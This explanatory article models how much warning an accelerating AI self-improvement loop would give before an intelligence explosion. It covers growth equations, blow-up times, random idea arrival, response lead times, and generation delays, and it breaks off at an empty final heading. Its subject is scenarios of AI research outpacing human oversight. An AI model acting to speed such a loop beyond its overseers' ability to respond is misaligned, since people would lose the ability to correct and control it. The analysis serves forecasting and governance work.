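# How much warning an accelerating AI feedback loop would give before it ran away

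## Feedback loops, blow-up and what counts as warning

In a self-improvement loop, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. If each cycle speeds up the next, AI progress could accelerate until years of advances take months or less, an outcome usually called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen. The amount of warning it would give is the time from when an observer could first tell that progress had left its earlier trend to when progress became extremely fast. That time depends on the law the growth follows, how much data the observer has, and who gets to see the data.

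The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that this machine "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

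"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a machine could match or beat human researchers without setting off an explosion. The remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them, or some other input, such as computing power for experiments, could run short.

The feedback loop already exists, but it still includes people. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the loop inside the company. By May of that year, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold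 speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In one AI safety experiment, Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap; two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust, and the company says AI cannot yet design its own successor without help.

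Figures like these measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics, because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. An observer looking for acceleration therefore has to measure capability itself over time.

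### Three growth laws

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its growth rate (the proportional increase per unit of time) stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up time.

Each law in the table starts at a capability of 1 and takes two years to double for the first time. The hyperbolic column follows an example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, who modelled the loop in 1985. In that example, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one.

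| Capability | Linear: years elapsed | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 10 | 3.875 |
| Length of the last doubling | 32 years | 2 years | about 6.5 weeks |

The doubling time lengthens under linear growth, stays fixed under exponential growth and shrinks only under hyperbolic growth. The times in the hyperbolic column never pass year four, however many rows are added. But the difference is modest early on. An observer who expected exponential growth would see the fourfold mark arrive in year three instead of year four, and would have to decide whether growth was following a different law or had just been unusually fast that year.

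Shrinking doubling times single out the hyperbola among these three laws, but not among all possible laws. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential and still have no blow-up. A quantity that squares itself every year goes from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. Each year contains twice as many doublings as the year before, but the quantity is finite on every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than hyperbolic growth once a model includes the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. The distinction matters less for warning than it may seem, because an observer needs to catch acceleration, and shrinking doubling times are evidence of it whether or not the underlying formula ever reaches infinity.

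### The standard equation

Many recent models of the loop reduce to one equation:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε)

Here A is software capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, c is a constant that sets the overall pace, and ε is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If ε is below zero, the growth rate falls as A rises (growth is linear when ε is −1).

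In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the equation from one that economists use for the production of ideas, dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, where E is research effort. The exponent λ measures returns to that effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, so ε = λ − β.

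The literature usually reports the returns ratio r, which is λ divided by β. In those terms ε = β(r − 1). An r above 1 means that the workforce the loop adds more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the ideas, and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the two cancel and growth is exponential. Below 1 progress slows, even with every researcher automated. (Notation varies: Ord writes r for the whole power, 1 + ε.)

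Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as central values, averaging earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research. That makes r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The value of r is highly uncertain. In two of the three subfields its 90% interval extends below 1, so the loop could fizzle out. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress attributed to research effort may be due to more chips.

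The equation needs care for two further reasons. First, nobody has settled what A should measure. Efficiency, meaning the same performance for less computing, fits the mathematics best because it translates directly into more automated researchers. But Ord objects that such a model describes an explosion in efficiency and leaves out the growth of intelligence itself. Second, the equation assumes full automation, which no company has reached. For today's partial loop, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They estimated that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips only if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. Measured progress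 can therefore speed up for a time, through more spending or a one-off gain from new tools, before the loop is strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

### Infinity and the extreme

When ε is above zero, the equation has a definite blow-up time, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* as 1/(ε·c·A₀^ε), where A₀ is the initial capability. Hardly anyone takes this as a forecast of infinite capability, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field does. The physical reasons, according to Chan and colleagues, are that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect frictions to bend any real curve into an S-shape well before the blow-up. The best-known precedent, a 1960 fit of a hyperbola to world population, predicted a blow-up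 on 13 November 2026, which did not happen.

Sandberg argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a hyperbola can still fit present and near-future growth well, even though it must eventually stop applying. On this reading, which Sandberg supports with a remark by the physicists Johansen and Sornette, the infinity marks a coming change of regime, in which some force that the model omits has to take over before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

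Time to the blow-up is therefore a poor measure of warning, because the blow-up will not happen. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which, taken literally, never occurs. Chan and colleagues use a looser definition, years of advances compressed into months or less, and acknowledge that it still needs to be made precise. A usable measure needs a stated event, called the extreme here, which might be a speed of progress or a level of capability.

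A tenfold increase in the pace of progress can serve as the extreme. A year's worth of advances at today's pace would then take about five weeks. With the central values above and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues find that progress reaches this pace after about 17 months. Li and colleagues put the blow-up for the same inputs at 19 months. The formula thus goes from ten times today's pace to infinity in its last two months. Measuring only to the tenfold mark leaves out those two months, where the formula is least trustworthy, and keeps most of the trajectory.

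It also matters whether the threshold is a speed or a level of capability. Steady exponential growth will reach any fixed level if it continues long enough, so a dangerous level could arrive on trend, and a detector of acceleration would correctly give no signal. Growth can reach a tenfold pace only by accelerating.

### Four dates and the warning time

There are four dates to distinguish. The onset is when the growth rate starts to rise above its earlier trend, which observers can usually identify only in retrospect. Detection is when someone with access to the measurements can reject steady growth at a stated error rate. Public knowledge is when people without that access learn of the finding. The fourth date is when the extreme occurs.

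The warning time is the interval from detection to the extreme. The definition should include the error rate, because otherwise an alarm that rang every day would count as giving a long warning of any explosion. Governments and others who depend on published evidence have only the interval from public knowledge to the extreme, which can be much shorter.

The following timeline uses the 17-month example, with acceleration starting at month 0. The detection and reporting dates are invented for illustration.

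| Case | Detection | Public knowledge | Extreme | Warning time | Part left to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection, quick report | month 5 | month 6 | month 17 | 12 months | 11 months |
| Late detection, quick report | month 11 | month 12 | month 17 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Early detection, slow report | month 5 | month 11 | month 17 | 12 months | 6 months |

A six-month delay gives the public six months less warning, whether the time is spent gathering data or withholding it. The delay for gathering data is hard to avoid because, under the same formula, progress at month 5 is only about a third faster than at the start, a difference that noise could easily hide. By month 11 progress is about 2.4 times as fast as at the start, which is easier to detect but leaves less warning time.

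Reporting delays are a choice, and in AI they may be long. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. In one case, the public learned of an estimated speed-up about a year after it apparently began. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, dates the work behind it to 11 weeks between August and October. METR found a pace roughly double the earlier one, and the baseline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the faster pace began around October 2025. Even when the assessment appeared, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found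 most informative.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) recommends monitoring for early signs, which assumes that there would be some. The most obvious candidate is a growth-rate precursor, a change in the pace of progress such as a run of successively shorter doubling times. Another comes from research on systems like lakes and climates, where a stable system may recover more and more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. This effect, called critical slowing down, could be detectable even while the trend looked normal. There might also be no sign, either because capability jumped or because it rose steadily but appeared to jump. Sandberg recounts a sketch of the second case by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low start. People barely notice differences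 below the human level, so they see almost no progress until the machine passes through the narrow human range and exceeds it.

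## How much time an accelerating growth law leaves

Suppose an observer already knows that AI software is improving according to the standard equation, dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), with a growth exponent ε above zero. The time left before A reaches infinity under this formula then depends only on ε and the current doubling time. This is a favourable case for warning, because a real observer would first need data to find out that growth was following such a law.

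### Time left from the doubling time

When A doubles, the growth rate c·A^ε rises by a factor of 2^ε, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes d months, the ones after it take d·2^(−ε), d·2^(−2ε) and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their lengths form a geometric series with a finite sum:

time left = d / (1 − 2^(−ε))

| Growth exponent ε | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time left, in doubling times | Time left if the next doubling takes 4.5 months | Rise in A before progress is ten times as fast |
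|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 14.9 | 67 months | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.2 | 87% | 7.7 | 35 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.39 | 76% | 4.2 | 19 months | about 370-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 9 months | 10-fold |

For small exponents the time left is close to 1.44/ε + 0.5 doubling times, so halving the exponent roughly doubles the time.

The growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so A must rise by a factor of 10^(1/ε) for the rate to rise tenfold, as the last column shows. If ε is 0.1, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, and it may not have that much room to improve. Weak acceleration therefore leaves more time and makes it more likely that growth never becomes extreme.

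Real growth will not follow the curve exactly, but a looser condition still limits the time left. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show that if capability I always grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above 1, it must blow up no later than time I₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)), where I₀ is the starting capability. With p equal to 1 + ε, this is the blow-up time of the standard equation, so growth faster than the equation predicts can only bring the date forward. If growth is no faster than a·I^p with p at or below 1, and a stays bounded, there is no blow-up. The time limit applies only if growth stays at or above the lower bound at every future level of capability. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from logged data, as the slope of log growth rate against log capability, but these data only cover levels that AI has already reached.

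### Time left from a change of pace

A related rule doesn't require knowing the exponent. When the growth rate is k times its starting value, 1/k of the original time remains. This is because the time to the blow-up, 1/(ε·c·A^ε), is 1/ε divided by the current growth rate, c·A^ε, so the two multiplied together always equal 1/ε.

At twice the original pace, half the time has gone and half remains. So the time that the growth rate took to double equals the time left. More generally, if the growth rate rose k-fold over a period of s months, then

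time left = s / (k − 1)

A rise of 10% in a year would leave ten more years, a rise of 50% two years, and a threefold rise six months.

The rule needs only two measurements of pace and the time between them. It also works on a capabilities index if equal gains in points stand for equal multiplications of A, since the growth rate is then the number of points gained per year. But when k is close to 1, the answer is very sensitive to error. An observer who measured a 10% rise in pace when the true figure was 20% would expect ten years but have only five years left.

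Even a large measured speed-up leaves a wide range of possible times. After METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the pace had risen smoothly along a hyperbola for a year, a 1.3-fold increase would leave more than three years before the blow-up, and a threefold increase would leave six months. If the pace had instead jumped once because of better tools and then stayed level, the rule would not apply, because growth would not be heading toward a blow-up.

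Growth reaches a stated extreme before it blows up. If the extreme is K times the original pace, it arrives when 1/K of the original time to the blow-up remains. An observer at k times the original pace therefore has 1/k − 1/K of that original time left before the extreme. If the extreme is ten times the original pace, 40% of the original time is left when the pace has doubled, and 10% is left when it has grown fivefold.

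### From a 4.5-month doubling to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues reach their figure of about 17 months to a tenfold pace by adding up nine successive doublings, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and an exponent of 0.39:

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Months elapsed | Pace relative to the start | Months left to the blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 19.0 |
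| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 1.7 |

After nine doublings, the pace is slightly more than ten times the original. Under the smooth formula, it reaches exactly ten times after 17.1 months, or nine tenths of 19 months.

A tenfold pace is a speed at one moment, so reaching it doesn't mean that software has made ten years of progress in the past year. In this example, software makes about 1.6 years of progress, measured at the starting pace, in the first twelve months, and about 3.2 years in the twelve months that end at the tenfold mark. A twelve-month period would contain ten years of progress only if it ended less than a day before the blow-up. Two people who both expect "a tenfold acceleration" could therefore have very different events in mind, which would happen at different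 times.

Li and colleagues point out that a "doubling time" of 4.5 months could mean the time software actually takes to double, or the time it would take if growth stayed at its current rate. Because growth is accelerating, a current rate equivalent to 4.5 months produces a first doubling in 3.9 months, and the blow-up comes after 16.7 months instead of 19. An observer who put the current slope of a capabilities index into the formula for completed doublings would overestimate the time left by more than two months.

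The exponent matters far more than this. Chan and colleagues draw on three central estimates of the returns ratio r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 in different areas of AI research. If β stays at their average value of 1.01, an r of 1.2 gives an exponent of about 0.2 and a blow-up after 34 months, while an r of 1.9 gives an exponent of about 0.9 and a blow-up after 10 months. The evidence behind the estimates is thin. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement among experts to the flawed data and models used so far. Economists developed the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but here it is applied to a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

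Chan and colleagues give 17 months on the condition that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears, and they count from full automation. They also assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Li and colleagues prove that, in their own version of the model, a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect would remove the blow-up.

### Progress as randomly timed ideas

The smooth equation gives a single date. But research advances through separate discoveries, some of which take longer than anyone expected, so Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a random process. In their model, each new idea multiplies A by a fixed factor. Ideas arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, so each idea makes the next one likely to come sooner. The waits are memoryless, so the chance of an idea in the coming week is the same whether the last one came yesterday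 or a year ago.

Randomness does not affect whether the process blows up. The threshold is still an r of 1, whatever the size of the ideas. But the size of the ideas has a large effect on the date. Li and colleagues kept the exponent at 0.39 and the initial average pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, and compared four sizes:

| Each idea improves software by | Average wait for the first idea | Average time to the blow-up | Range containing 90% of outcomes | Chance of a blow-up within 12 months |
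|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

With small ideas, hundreds of short waits average out, so the date of the blow-up is almost certain. Large ideas make the date much less predictable because it depends on only a few waits. Most of the time usually goes on the first one or two, and one slow start can delay the blow-up by years. The average date is later for large ideas because the pace cannot rise until the first idea arrives, whereas under the smooth equation it rises from the first day. But an early blow-up is also much more likely, since two or three discoveries that happen to come quickly are enough. For anyone who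 has to prepare, that greater chance of an early blow-up matters more than the later average.

The 17-month calculation fits into this table. Li and colleagues show that 17 months is, up to rounding, the average time that nine doubling-sized ideas take. If progress comes in such ideas, the blow-up could plausibly come after anywhere from 10 to 32 months.

Real ideas vary in size, which makes the timing even less predictable. Li and colleagues prove that among all distributions of idea size with the same average blow-up time and the same starting rate of ideas, equal-sized ideas give the smallest relative spread in blow-up time. In one family of unequal sizes that they solve exactly, the relative spread is up to about 40% larger. It is hard to tell which row of the table resembles AI research, because the size of an "idea" in the model has no direct counterpart in data. A small gain in training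 efficiency and a new way of training models could each count as one idea.

### Why the forecast does not sharpen

In this model, the relative uncertainty about when the blow-up will happen never shrinks, although forecasts of most events improve as the event gets closer. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining time, measured in units of the current average wait for an idea, has the same probability distribution at every moment before the blow-up, regardless of what has happened so far. This is because an idea speeds up all future ideas by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole.

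With doubling-sized ideas, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times it. At the start, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. After three doublings, the average time left is 8.4 months and the range is 4.3 to 14.2. After six, the average is 3.8 months and the range is 1.9 to 6.3. The range narrows in months, but its upper end is always 3.3 times its lower end.

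While researchers wait for an idea, the expected time left in this model stays the same, so each month without one pushes the forecast date back by a month. When an idea arrives, the date becomes earlier. For doubling-sized ideas at the start, the first arrival cuts the expected time left from 19 months to 14.5. An observer who saw the forecast slip for half a year might conclude that the danger was receding, even though the model predicts this slippage between discoveries.

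The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the exponent and the size of the ideas. An observer who did not know these at first could learn them as ideas came in, and might forecast better for a while. The result also depends on memoryless waits and on gains that always multiply capability. If observers could see research progress in advance, for example through partial results, the waits would not be memoryless and the end would be more predictable than the theorem implies.

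### What an uncertain exponent does

Nobody knows the exponent ε, and this uncertainty affects the wait differently from random timing. Under the smooth equation, the time to the blow-up is 1/(ε·g), where g is the current growth rate, so an exponent near zero means an extremely long wait. The wait exceeds t exactly when ε is below 1/(g·t). If exponents just above zero are about equally plausible, the probability of such a small exponent is proportional to 1/t, so waiting twice as long only halves the chance that the blow-up is still to come.

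When the probability of a longer wait falls this slowly, the expected wait is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that this holds even if the observer is certain that the exponent ε is above zero and that a blow-up will therefore happen. The proof requires only that the observer's probability density for ε does not vanish as ε approaches zero. Random timing alone does not make the expected wait infinite, because with a known exponent the chance of a very long wait falls exponentially.

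Li and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a distribution for r that matches one published 90% interval, 0.727 to 2.094. About a quarter of the distribution lies below 1, where there is no blow-up. In the other three quarters, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. If the cases with no blow-up count as infinitely long waits, the overall median is about 27 months. The distribution is illustrative, and a different choice would change all these numbers.

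The expected date of an intelligence explosion is useless here because it is pulled later by scenarios in which acceleration is so weak that the pace takes years to double. The median is more informative, and a person planning a response would look at the early part of the distribution. The long waits are little guide to that part, which includes scenarios in which half the available time is gone in a few months.

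### Simulations of progress in one year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much progress would fit into a year, rather than using a single exponent to calculate when growth would become infinite. Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI can fully automate AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. After that, they hold computing power constant and count only software improvements.

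Their simulation differs from the 17-month calculation in two ways. First, software progress immediately speeds up when the automated researchers start work, by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Second, software can improve only up to a ceiling, which is between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the starting point. Each doubling changes the length of the next one according to r, much as in the standard equation, but r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

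This decline in r stops the acceleration well before software stops improving. From Davidson and Houlden's median starting value of 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. They give a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial boost.

They drew the uncertain values at random many times and recorded the results:

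| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures refer to overall AI progress, including the part that has recently come from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of overall progress. Making three years of overall progress in one year through software alone therefore requires six years of software progress in that year.

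The initial boost seems to account for much of the result. If the pace stayed constant, a boost of at least sixfold would deliver three years of overall progress in one year, and about 60% of the boosts in the distribution are that large. Ten years of progress would need a boost of at least twentyfold, and about 17% are that large. The simulated chances of the two outcomes are almost the same as these percentages. Later acceleration raises the total in some runs, and the ceiling or falling returns reduce it in others.

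The amount of warning depends heavily on whether progress speeds up gradually or gets an immediate boost. In the 17-month calculation, the pace takes that long to rise tenfold after full automation, and observers can watch the doublings shorten. In the simulation, a large part of the speed-up is present on the first day of full automation, so the warning would have to come before then. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI capabilities and the pace of software progress rise gradually before full automation, and it supported the same broad conclusions about the amount of progress.

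The model's inputs are weak. One source for the size of the initial boost was a survey of five researchers. Asked directly, they estimated 2 to 20 times the current overall pace, averaging 5 (geometric mean). When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average was 14. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation of such guesses for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

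They also assume that no one pauses to check the results for safety, that past relationships between efficiency and capability continue, and that AI does not discover a radically new approach. They think that without such a discovery, progress averaged over a year could exceed ten times the recent pace but would not reach thirty times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the new evidence from Anthropic moved him moderately towards expecting an explosion. He still sees the main question as whether the loop can accelerate with a fixed amount of computing power.

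### How early a response has to start

A warning is useful only if people can finish responding before the extreme arrives. Because the time left scales with the current doubling time, Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the doubling time instead of a calendar date. In their example with doubling-sized ideas and an exponent of 0.39, there is a 95% chance that at least 2.15 expected doubling times remain. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, a twelve-month response therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months.

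The 17-month calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. A response that takes twelve months would miss the 95% standard even if it began on the first day, although the blow-up is 19 months away on average. The longest response that could still meet the standard takes 9.7 months.

On average 4.2 doubling times remain, so a planner who ignored randomness would think a twelve-month response could safely wait until the doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months. The response would then come too late about half the time. Waiting is less dangerous when progress comes in smaller steps. The table of idea sizes implies that the response could start at a doubling time of about 3.5 months with 1% steps, but would have to start at nearly 8 months with tenfold steps.

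These limits measure the time until the blow-up, so they overstate the time left before any earlier extreme. In the smooth version of the example, the tenfold pace arrives 1.9 months before the blow-up, which shortens the available time by that much. Establishing that the doubling time has fallen shortens it further. Li and colleagues study that problem in a separate theorem, in which large, infrequent ideas leave the observer little time after obtaining the evidence.

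Many responses take longer than twelve months. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. A response that takes two years would need to start while the doubling time was at least 11 months, under the same assumptions and 95% standard. If a company reached full automation with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a two-year response would need to have started before then, based on a forecast.

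A quicker measure could give a slower one time to take effect. In Li and colleagues' model, if the company moved a constant share of its automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety, the blow-up would still happen, but later. With λ at 1.40, moving half of them makes the remaining time about 2.6 times as long. This adds about 31 months if 19 months are left, but only a little more than three if two are left.

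## Delays and ceilings that prevent a blow-up

In the standard equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists, and there is always another improvement to find. In practice, training and deploying a new model takes time, and software and chips have limits. Either fact rules out a blow-up. But warning time is counted only up to the stated extreme, so a delay or a ceiling adds warning only if it noticeably slows progress before then.

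### Why a blow-up needs ever shorter generations

A self-improvement loop moves in steps, because a new AI system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord therefore argues that a blow-up depends almost entirely on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go round the loop once.

If every generation takes three months, the loop goes round forty times in a decade. Each round adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite at the end of the decade, and on any other date. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if the loop goes round infinitely many times before then, which requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite.

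The table compares two invented loops. In the loop with fixed generations, each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 8. In the loop with shrinking generations, each generation doubles capability but takes half as long as the one before.

| Generations completed | Fixed: months elapsed | Fixed: capability | Shrinking: months elapsed | Shrinking: capability |
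|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 5.25 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,024 | 5.63 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 5.81 | 32 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 quadrillion | 5.99 | 1,024 |

The loop with fixed generations grows faster than any exponential but never blows up. The loop with shrinking generations blows up at month six. It would blow up on the same date even if each generation added only one unit of capability, because the gains only need to add up without limit.

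Shrinking generation times are not enough to cause a blow-up. If each generation took 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generation time would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit. Ord shows that no gains, however large, could then produce a blow-up.

Falling doubling times don't show whether a loop will blow up. Dividing each generation's length by the number of doublings it delivers gives 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months for the fixed loop, and 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months for the shrinking one. The first two figures are identical, and both series fall towards zero. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date.

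Smooth equations also allow this kind of growth, but only in a narrow range. The equation dA/dt = A·log A gives a double exponential, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Replacing the right-hand side with A^1.001 gives a blow-up. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought the logarithmic form more plausible because it never reaches infinity in finite time.

The fixed loop in the table also takes longer to reach ten times its starting pace. It starts at one doubling per three months and produces ten doublings in its tenth generation, which begins at month 27. The shrinking loop passes a tenfold pace in its fifth generation, which begins after 5.6 months. But this extra time depends on how fast the gains grow. If fixed generations produced 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 doublings, the loop would pass a tenfold pace in its fifth generation, which begins at month 12, and an observer would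 have only four completed generations to judge from.

### A fixed delay in the standard equation

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a delay to the standard equation. An improvement joins the automated workforce only after a deployment time D, but it makes further ideas harder to find at once:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·[k·A(t − D)]^λ

Here k converts software capability into research effort. If B = A^β, the equation becomes dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant. Over any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on the values of B from the period before. Those values are finite, so B can grow by only a finite amount in each period. This rules out a blow-up for any fixed delay, however short, and any r, however large.

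If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in each period of length D. If r is 1.386 and the delay D is three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The total points gained on a capabilities index that tracks this logarithm would eventually double equally often.

This long-run result is of little use for predicting the first few years, so the next table gives numerical solutions of the delayed equation, using the central values of λ and β. In both cases, software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and in the delayed case it had been improving at that rate beforehand.

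| Months elapsed | Pace without a delay | Pace with a three-month delay | Blow-up date inferred from the delayed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | month 25 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.7 | month 28 |
| 15 | 10 | 2.1 | month 29 |
| 24 | past the blow-up | 3.7 | month 33 |
| 36 | past the blow-up | about 10 | month 40 |

The three-month delay postpones the tenfold pace by about 21 months, from month 15 to about month 36, because it holds back every round of the feedback.

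The last column gives the blow-up date an observer would infer by assuming hyperbolic growth, for which the time left is s/(k − 1), where k is the pace after s months. This date would stay fixed if the growth were truly hyperbolic, but with a delay it keeps moving later, which could in principle reveal that no blow-up was coming. However, it moves by only about four months between months 6 and 15, and an error of 0.05 in the pace measured at month 6 would also shift it by three or four months. Large, randomly timed discoveries also push the forecast date back, even when a blow-up is coming.

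The theorem applies only if every improvement goes through the delay. Li and colleagues say it does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel. AI agents that rewrite their own tools nearly have such a channel, since that loop can take seconds. Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

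### When generations stop getting shorter

The generation time isn't fixed, but it is unlikely to reach zero. Better AI could shorten many steps, but Ord expects each to have a minimum length. The loops he considers range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving the main training run, to decades for replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology. Forethought also treats the time needed to train new systems as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

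In Ord's sketch of what might follow, progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers, and accelerates as automation shortens the generations. When generations can get no shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, provided each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor. Progress then levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

The effect on warning time depends on the minimum time a generation can take. Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes 10% less time than the last, starting from three months. Without a minimum, this loop blows up after 30 months and reaches a tenfold pace at month 27, when a generation takes about nine days. A minimum of three days would prevent the blow-up, but the loop would still reach the tenfold pace at month 27. A minimum of one month would hold the pace at three times its starting value from month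 20, so the loop would never reach the tenfold pace.

Until month 20, all three cases would produce exactly the same data, so more precise measurements of capability could not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know how much further companies could shorten training and deployment. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

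### Ceilings and bottlenecks

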